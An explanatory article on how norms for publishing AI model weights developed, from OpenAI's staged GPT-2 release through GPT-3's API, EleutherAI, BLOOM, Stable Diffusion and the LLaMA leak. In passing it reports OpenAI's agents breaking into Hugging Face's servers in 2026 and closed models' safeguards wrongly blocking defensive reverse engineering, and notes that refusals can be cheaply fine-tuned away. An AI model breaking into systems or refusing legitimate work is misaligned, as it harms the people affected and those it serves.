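# Release norms for open-weight AI models since 2019

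## What does publishing a model's weights mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, are available for anyone to download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, or not at all. Developers, researchers and governments have argued about which models should be open since 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. These arguments have produced release norms, which are shared expectations about when and how a developer should publish a model, whether or not a law requires it. These norms have shifted several times since GPT-2. Open-weight models have also grown, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

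### What weights are, and what it takes to run them

To run a language model, a program converts text into numbers and combines them, in many successive layers, with billions of stored numbers called weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text to improve the predictions. Anything the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming is stored in the weights.

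A model's weights are ordinary files on a disk. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models whose weights range from 2.2 gigabytes, for a model small enough for phones, to 758 gigabytes. The largest model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, the stage that uses most of the computing power. Someone who downloads its weights gets the result without paying for the training.

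Running the model takes the file, a program that carries out the calculation, and hardware with enough memory to hold the weights. Memory is the expensive part. A first estimate of the memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes each one occupies, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, needs 810 gigabytes. Storing each number less precisely, in one byte, halves that but reduces quality somewhat. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate that the one-byte form needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. The two-byte form, with working memory for the longest texts the model accepts, needs twelve, or $300,000.

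Kimi K3 is about seven times larger, but NVIDIA lists its weights in a four-bit format, half a byte per parameter, so they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD describes a setup that fits the model on a single server with eight of its processors. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, takes 51.8 gibibytes, or 28.8 at lower precision, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. It added that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

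People who can't buy the hardware can rent it by the hour or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish what is available from what is accessible, because a model can be free to download and still too expensive for a university department to run. The cost keeps most individuals from running the largest models at home, but it does little to stop an organisation with a budget, and it gives the developer no control over what that organisation does.

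### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can improve the model's handling of a language, teach it a specialist task, or change its tone or which requests it refuses. It costs far less than building the model did. The K2 Team's heavy fine-tuning of its largest model used 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the pre-training total, and outsiders usually use much less. Adjusting every weight of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times as much as running it. Methods that train only a small set of additional numbers have spread because they need less memory, though they can give weaker results.

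*JFinBench* (2026), a knowledge test built from Japanese financial certification exams, provides one measurement of how much further training changes a model. Across the nine open-weight models in the comparison, scores correlated strongly with parameter count (0.82). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, scored 3.5 points higher than the original at the same size. Further training removes a model's refusals much more easily than it adds knowledge.

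### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, the phrase means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. Weights are closer to the finished program, because users can run and alter them but cannot see from them how the developer produced them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that "open source" usually overstates how transparent a release is, since most developers withhold the training data or part of the code.

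The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has tried to define open-source AI as well. Under *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a system qualifies if its code, data and parameters are freely available on approved legal terms. Developers need not release all of the data, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (InfoQ, 2024).

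Kimi K3 is open-weight but not open-source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires information about the training data. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the training data, its size and how Moonshot AI collected it as undisclosed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* nonetheless describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source. Moonshot's licence lets anyone download, use, modify and sell the model free of charge, with conditions for large businesses. For example, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. The K2 Team disclosed much more about K2-Horizon, publishing 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions of the models, the training logs and the code. For most questions of safety, the distinction between open-weight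 and open-source matters less, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

### The range of release options

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. She treated gating, or vetting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to the middle levels. The table follows her order but gives gated downloads their own row and omits staged release, which is a schedule for moving between levels.

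| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Read whatever the developer announces | Everything |
| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app | Who uses the model, its filters, whether it stays online |
| API access | Build software on the model, sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | The same, plus limits on volume and a record of use |
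| Gated download | Run and alter the model after approval | Who receives the first copies |
| Free download | Run and alter the model without asking | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Full release | Also study and repeat the training | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |

Hosted and API access are forms of structured access, in which people use the model under conditions the developer can enforce and never receive the weights. Staged release means publishing in steps, for example to vetted users first or starting with smaller versions, and checking for problems between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months. Staged release depends on the weights not leaking early. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked after twelve days. Solaiman is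 sceptical of gated downloads because an approved user can pass the files on, though she still counts the gate as a barrier.

The most important step in opening up a model is the move from API access to downloadable weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) separates closed from open models at the point where weights become publicly available, because a developer who has not released the weights can still update filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

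### What the developer gives up

The first loss is recall. A developer can open a closed model on any day it likes, but can't close a published one, because copies sit on machines it has never heard of. Waiting therefore keeps both choices alive and publishing uses one up. That is an argument for care, and it doesn't settle any particular case, since delay also holds back the benefits and may prevent little if similar models are already public. (The risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible is its marginal risk.)

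A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor and ban people who run the model themselves. CBS News reports that Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, discovered people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot could do none of this for someone running Kimi K3 on their own server. A hosting company can still monitor its own customers, but a user who doesn't want to be monitored can move elsewhere. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that providers of closed models also have only a narrow view of what people do with the output.

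Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its built-in refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that users can also weaken these refusals by accident when they fine-tune the model on ordinary, harmless data. A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but a corrected open-weight model helps only those who switch to it. Licences don't reliably prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

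All this puts more weight on what the developer does beforehand, including tests of how dangerous its own model becomes when someone alters it.

### What users gain

Users gain much of the control that the developer loses. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines, so confidential records never leave the building, and a clinic without a reliable internet connection can run it offline. The version also stays the same until the user decides to change it, whereas the provider of a closed service may alter or withdraw a model that somebody has built a product on.

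The other large practical gain is that people can adapt the model to their own needs. Tse and colleagues mention languages with few speakers online and specialised professional work, which large providers have little reason to serve. Researchers also benefit. Those working on interpretability, who try to explain a model's output by examining its internal calculations, often need the weights themselves, and outside auditors can check a developer's claims without asking its permission. They can't repeat the training without the data and code, which a release like K2-Horizon includes.

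Open weights make users less dependent on one supplier, which helps when that supplier's model refuses a task. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus. Their safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. It's a single case, but it suggests that safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

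The economic benefit is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically, so they relied on estimates for open-source software and open science, which may or may not apply.

### How to tell that a norm exists

No organisation issues binding rules on when to publish weights. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that no standard or standards body existed for responsible release, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025, and Tse and colleagues still saw no consensus on risk management for open-weight models in late 2026. Release norms therefore have to be inferred from what developers do, the reasons they feel obliged to give, and what governments ask for.

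Conduct is the hardest of these to fake, but the motives behind it can be unclear. Solaiman's survey of releases between 2018 and 2022 shows large companies increasingly closing their most powerful models. Either fear of misuse or a wish to keep a valuable product from competitors could explain that pattern.

A company's stated reasons help to tell the two apart, even when they are self-serving, because it picks reasons it expects others to accept. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and argued that open models help defenders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his disagreement within days. Both sides evidently thought they needed to defend their positions on safety grounds. A company's failure to explain itself is also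 informative. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series at the time without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework, which suggests that the framework imposed little public obligation in practice.

Government requests show what officials expect, and they range from advice to law. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, for example, advises safety measures before release for both open and closed models. A request that developers ignore is poor evidence of a shared norm, and so is a policy that has never required a company to give anything up. Zhang writes that the safety policies most large developers now publish remain largely untested under pressure. The strongest evidence of a norm is a developer delaying or giving up a release it could have profited from and saying why, and its competitors doing the same.

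## Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-2, and what followed?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and explained in the same post why it would not publish the full model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor GPT, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more, though not reliably. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half of the model's samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

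OpenAI was concerned that the model would make deceptive text cheap to produce in bulk. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing messages as possible misuses. It therefore published a much smaller version and a technical paper, and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss how to publish such work. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's post about the decision.

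### Four releases in nine months

In its February post, OpenAI gave no timetable for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It described staged release as a method in May, when it published the second version.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a version less useful for deception |
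| May | 355 million | Risk well below that of the full model; many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, many useful applications, findings from outside partners |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | Small gain in credibility over the previous version; no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, which OpenAI later put down to a counting error.)

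The reasoning behind the August decision is the hardest to follow. OpenAI concluded that month that laboratories could coordinate their releases, though with difficulty, that people found synthetic text convincing, and that such text was hard to detect. The last two findings are reasons to wait, and OpenAI wrote that the research on persuasion made it more cautious. The accompanying technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), makes a clearer case for going ahead, citing minimal evidence of misuse and benefits such as code completion and grammar correction.

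In November OpenAI gave an additional reason for the staged release that was unrelated to the model's risk. It wanted to give the field a complete example of the process to learn from, so it kept to its plan even though other developers had released larger language models since August.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Four universities received early access to the larger models under contract. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish on safety grounds, which meant it could block evidence about its own decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

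Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people believed GPT-2's output. For their main survey, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. Software removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people each rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model.

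This is thin support. The stories all came from one article on one subject. A propagandist can also choose the best output, so the top of the range matters more than the average. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the full model perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next version down. The comparison was also with a model that OpenAI had published three months earlier. A developer that judges each step only against the previous one can approve a series of small increases without assessing the total.

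Automatic detection worked better than human judgement, but not well enough to rely on. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell on passages shorter than about 70 words, and an earlier, simpler detector dropped to 76 percent when OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

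The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The altered models soon reproduced the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, though they occasionally argued the opposite side. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch, but the detector almost never mislabelled human writing. The researchers therefore argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a single network, that would justify suspicion. The study showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but it did not show that any had done so.

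OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse but few explicit plans, and no sign that anyone was writing the code. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by May. They sorted possible attackers into unskilled individuals, people able to build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-resourced groups such as state agencies. Monitoring forums could reveal little about state agencies, and the researchers knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of visible misuse on the forums could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very useful for deception, and nobody ran a comparison that could distinguish between the two explanations.

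### The replications

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and most of those known to have a comparable model held it back. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. At first they gave the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, and they published them several months later. Hugging Face, then known for its language software, kept some of its models private, and the start-up AI21 Labs offered only a version the same size as models already public.

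In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, nearly ended the delay. He reported in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he had trained a full-size model in about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips. He had intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum*, he added that his model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's, even though he had copied the design.

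In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2* because they wanted others to build on it. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. A full-size model was therefore public about six months after OpenAI's announcement, so the staged release withheld much less in its last three months than in its first six.

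The delay lasted only as long as every group able to release a comparable model chose not to. Leahy's restraint could prolong it only until someone less persuaded was able to train one, and the cost of training has fallen steeply since. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training a model of GPT-2's standard now takes about three hours on one eight-chip server and costs $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019.

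### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Some critics doubted that withholding GPT-2 delayed any threat. The day after the announcement, the teaching group fast.ai asked in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) how much more computing power GPT-2 required than models others could already build. The previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, also argued that such models were not dangerous. When his team released the language model CTRL later that year, he accepted that such models carried dangers but said this was a reason for openness, because researchers need the tools to prepare defences.

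Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, made that case in more detail. He argued that malicious groups would build their own generators anyway, and that the best detector of machine-written text was the model that had written it. Grover detected text from its own family of models with 92 percent accuracy. OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted him. Its best detector was built from RoBERTa, a model designed to analyze text rather than generate it, and consistently outperformed a detector of similar size built from GPT-2. Training it required samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May while still withholding the larger models. Researchers could therefore study detection without the weights, at least for text from an unaltered GPT-2.

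The complaint about harm to research was stronger. Few academics could afford to train such a model, and those outside the four partner universities had to wait. Solaiman and colleagues conceded much of this. Each partnership agreement had taken extensive negotiation, and they suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. They also warned against letting private sharing disadvantage researchers with little computing power.

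The publicity was awkward for OpenAI too. Calling a product dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and the press repeated the warning less tentatively than OpenAI had made it in its February post. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) still described the model that way on the day of the final release. OpenAI's own monitoring suggested that the coverage had prompted people to start discussing misuse. In a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) quotes, Clark called it a big problem to use imagined future risks to justify present policy, because people are bad at judging how severe those risks are. He still stood by the original recommendation that governments monitor the technology.

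### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides compared GPT-2's release to practice in computer security. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan used the same comparison against OpenAI, since the delay for software flaws is often only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds.

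They first considered what attackers and defenders each gain from publication. Publication helps attackers only if they could not have got the knowledge otherwise and are able to apply it. It therefore most helps those skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Published weights extend that group to people who could never have paid for the training. Defenders gain if they learn something new, a defence exists, and they can put it in place at a tolerable cost.

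By this test, disclosing software flaws helps defenders, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates carry it to millions of machines. Many misuses of AI instead exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis contains no measurements. It also covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of openness, so it cannot settle by itself whether to publish.

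Researchers often say that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. OpenAI had used this argument in May, when it cited the ability of others to train an equivalent model. Shevlane and Dafoe recommended excluding it from the decision. They wanted researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone can justify publishing by saying that others will. The proposed rule is sensible where most developers will follow it, but where one capable group is certain to publish anyway, a developer who follows it gives up the benefits of release and prevents little misuse.

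### GPT-3 and the move to hosted access

In June 2020 OpenAI launched an API for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, but did not publish the weights. OpenAI had to approve each user and any product built on the model. It allowed uses it considered safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and decided sensitive cases individually. It discouraged open-ended chatbots but was likely to accept one that answered only mathematics questions.

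Only months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had described a public interface for producing synthetic text at scale as a substantial threat, because it would make misuse possible for people without technical skills. OpenAI responded by running the interface itself and controlling who used it.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) reports that OpenAI's motives for hosted access were partly commercial and partly a concern about uses such as mass-produced disinformation. Both motives led to the same design, because a company that keeps the weights can charge for each request and also police misuse, so an outsider cannot tell from the arrangement which motive mattered more. OpenAI had eventually published GPT-2 in full, but hosted access had no planned end, and a company earning money from it had little reason to set one.

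Shevlane made the general case for this approach. Weights are both information that people can copy and a tool, and a developer can let someone use the tool without handing over the information. He argued that holding back part of the information works badly because a recipient who knows enough to use a model for good purposes usually knows enough to use it for bad ones. Microsoft researchers had released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers could be offensive. Users could complete the system with substitute code they found online.

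Toby Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access because OpenAI's only control was the size of the version it released, and a smaller version is worse at everything, including harmless work. He also says structured access requires controls that stop users from changing or rebuilding the model, and GPT-2 had none.

He took seriously the objection that this concentrates power in the developer, and replied that governments could set the rules of access or require companies to admit outside researchers. He also questioned whether open release spreads power. It lets each user use the technology freely but gives them no say over how others use it, and organisations that already have money, data and legal authority may gain the most. This second point is a fair correction to loose claims that open release "democratises" AI. His first reply depended on institutions that did not yet exist, and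 until they did, the company selling access also chose who could have it.

### What became a norm

OpenAI tried to turn its experiment into shared practice. In March 2019 it hosted a discussion of publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and research groups together, and that summer the two began a joint project. Salesforce tested a process based on the project before releasing CTRL. The Partnership published its recommendations in 2021, focusing on when and how to publish research to increase its benefits and limit its harms. Shevlane thought this focus was too narrow because it concerned what information to share and mostly left out the conditions under which people could use a model.

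Other developers accepted that they should consider misuse before publishing a powerful language model and explain their decision. Grover's creators delayed its larger versions, Leahy withheld his model, and Socher, who chose to publish, still felt he had to address the dangers. Solaiman noted in 2023 that some researchers still recommended staged release, and the Chinese developer Z.AI used it for an open-weight model in 2026.

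Developers had not agreed on how long a delay should last or what finding should stop a release. OpenAI said in August 2019 that a partner's results or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans, but it never said how much misuse would be enough. Developers also had no reliable way to coordinate. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether another laboratory was about to publish something similar, and afterwards it could find out little about how far the replications had got. Developers who disagreed with a delay did not have to wait, and by 2024 it was again common to publish the weights of large models.

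## Why did publishing weights become common again by 2024?

Connor Leahy, the student who decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI the next year to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. Others then published large models too, and by July 2024 anyone could download a language model that matched the best closed ones on several benchmarks. By then, volunteers had rebuilt some of what OpenAI withheld, research groups had tried licences that limited who could use a model or for what, a start-up had released an image generator to everyone, and large firms had found that free models helped their business.

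The table gives the largest version of each model.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Who could use it | Developer's safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone, for any purpose | Safety researchers need the weights; attackers can build their own |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone, for any purpose | The same, and companies are likelier than individuals to do large-scale harm |
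| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers, non-commercially | Outsiders can study its flaws; vetting limits misuse |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, except for listed uses | Public scrutiny, with legal limits on use |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | About 1 billion | Anyone, except for listed uses | Users are responsible; an optional filter blocks some images |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 65 billion | Approved researchers, non-commercially | Research can reduce its flaws; vetting limits misuse |
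| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | Anyone but the largest companies, except for listed uses | Outside scrutiny; safety training for the chat version |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Anyone, for any purpose | Community development counters bias and censorship |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | Much as for Llama 2 | Tests found little added risk; openness is safer overall |

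### Volunteers rebuild GPT-3

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. EleutherAI told the US Senate in a statement that its founders felt OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 was holding back research on the limits and biases of such models. The group published GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows any use, including commercial use.

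On its blog, EleutherAI defended publishing weights mainly as a help to safety research, because interpretability work needs them and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 had existed for a while without causing a catastrophe, so the group was confident that another model of that size would not cause one. It also claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that any well-funded group could build such a model just by enlarging a simple design. The group thought putting a model behind a paid API looked like "security theatre", since it demanded little of the company and left cheap troll farms unaffected.

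The 99 percent figure is a guess, and the group overestimated how easily others could catch up. It wrote that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, just about anyone could. But GPT-NeoX-20B came out 20 months after OpenAI launched GPT-3 and had about a ninth as many parameters. The first models as large as GPT-3 that outsiders could download came from Meta and from a consortium with a national supercomputer.

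EleutherAI accepted that some models should stay private. It said it would not release one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Its case for publishing therefore depended on similar models already existing, and it did not say at what size between 20 billion and a quadrillion parameters that case would fail.

By early 2022, developers usually withheld the weights of large language models. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper that accompanied EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, describes groups writing about their models without releasing them, mostly citing the harm that public access would cause. EleutherAI's researchers objected that the people who made this argument went on using the models themselves. They also thought that companies and governments rich enough to train a model were far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual.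 That may be true, but publishing the weights adds new users without restricting companies and governments, so the case for release depends on how much harm and how much useful work the new users add. As evidence of useful work, the researchers could cite seven pieces of research on the limits and ethics of language models that had relied on earlier public releases.

### Licences that choose the users or the uses

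In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, a language model with as many parameters as GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, but researchers had to apply for OPT-175B, and its licence prohibited commercial use. Meta argued that outside researchers could not study the bias and toxicity of large models without access to them, and that vetting applicants would prevent misuse.

BLOOM followed in July. BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, trained it on a French public supercomputer. EleutherAI lists it among the projects its members seeded or contributed to. BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but wrote a new kind of licence for it, the Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. For example, users may not spread disinformation in order to harm people, give medical advice with the model, or present its text as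 human writing. Anyone who shares the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

Such a licence gives the developer a legal claim against a company that openly breaks it. It does little to deter a fraudster using the model on a private machine, who is already breaking more serious laws. Vetting should work better against fraudsters, as long as no approved user passes the files on.

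### An image generator for everyone

Stability AI, a London start-up, published Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under a licence modelled on BLOOM's. The model generated images from text and ran on a good gaming graphics card. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, was then available only as a hosted service with a waiting list and filters. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could disable it by editing the code. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, said that users were responsible for whether they acted ethically and legally.

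OpenAI had found little sign that anyone misused GPT-2, but misuse of Stable Diffusion was plain within months. The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) complained that people had used the model to make violent and sexual images, including pornographic fakes of real people. It added that 96 percent of such fakes feature women, but this seems to be a misreading, since the headline of the article it cites gives 96 percent as the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. The harm to individuals did not stop other developers from publishing language models.

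### LLaMA's gate, leak and letter

In November 2022, shortly before LLaMA, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, and put a demonstration online. Its output included invented research papers and text on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut the demonstration down after three days of criticism. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed this reaction when asked why LLaMA was not open to all. Meta therefore vetted LLaMA's users at least partly because it feared another scandal.

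Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the weights case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a non-commercial licence meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta hoped that smaller models would let people without large computing budgets study bias, toxicity and false statements. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size. A stolen copy would therefore be useful to people with modest hardware.

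About a week later, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. It did not deny the leak and stood by its approach. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

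Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*) that the leak had put LLaMA "in the worst place of all". The model was still relatively closed to the public, he said, but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it. The licence kept law firms that respected it from building on LLaMA, but it didn't stop spammers. Jack Clark of Anthropic saw the release as part of a "race to the bottom" from tight control to wide circulation, and thought Meta was using openness to set itself apart from its competitors.

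On 6 June 2023 the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that open models allow research that closed ones don't and can keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they wrote that Meta should have expected the weights to spread, appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk, and had published far less about safety than OpenAI had for GPT-4. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop the files from spreading, and whether it had considered an API instead.

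The senators had weaker evidence that LLaMA had done harm. They noted that LLaMA wrote a message from someone posing as a son who needs money, while ChatGPT refused. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, a finished product, to refuse some requests, while LLaMA was a raw model without such training. Their examples of actual use were Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers took offline after it gave false and troubling answers, and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They wrote only that spam and cybercrime were "easy to imagine". One of their questions has stayed more relevant. They asked whether Meta had a policy for when a model should not be public at all, for example because it was highly capable at particular tasks.

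The letter had no legal force. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on it but told his staff that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Six weeks later, Meta published a stronger model on looser terms.

### Did the leak cause Llama 2?

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a condition aimed mainly at Meta's largest competitors. This time Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, had testers try to get harmful responses from them, and described both at length. This addressed part of the senators' criticism, though anyone with the weights could undo the training.

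The best evidence that the leak changed Meta's mind comes from LeCun, who told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. Developers and researchers wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, urging Meta to open the model, and the leaders began weekly calls to debate the next release. Some executives worried that Meta could never charge for something it had given away, or that it would face legal trouble if somebody used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg decided by midsummer. Most of the demand came from people who could try LLaMA only because of the leak. At the time, VentureBeat also credited the leak, rather than Meta's own release, with giving developers around the world full access to a model of this quality.

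LeCun had wanted an open release and was looking back more than a year later at a decision that had gone well, so his account is not neutral. Meta also favoured openness long before the leak. LeCun says Zuckerberg assured him when he joined in 2013 that the company already published its platform software. Meta had released Galactica openly only months before LLaMA, so requiring applications for LLaMA was a recent retreat from its usual practice. The LLaMA paper, written before the leak, already promised larger models but did not say on what terms.

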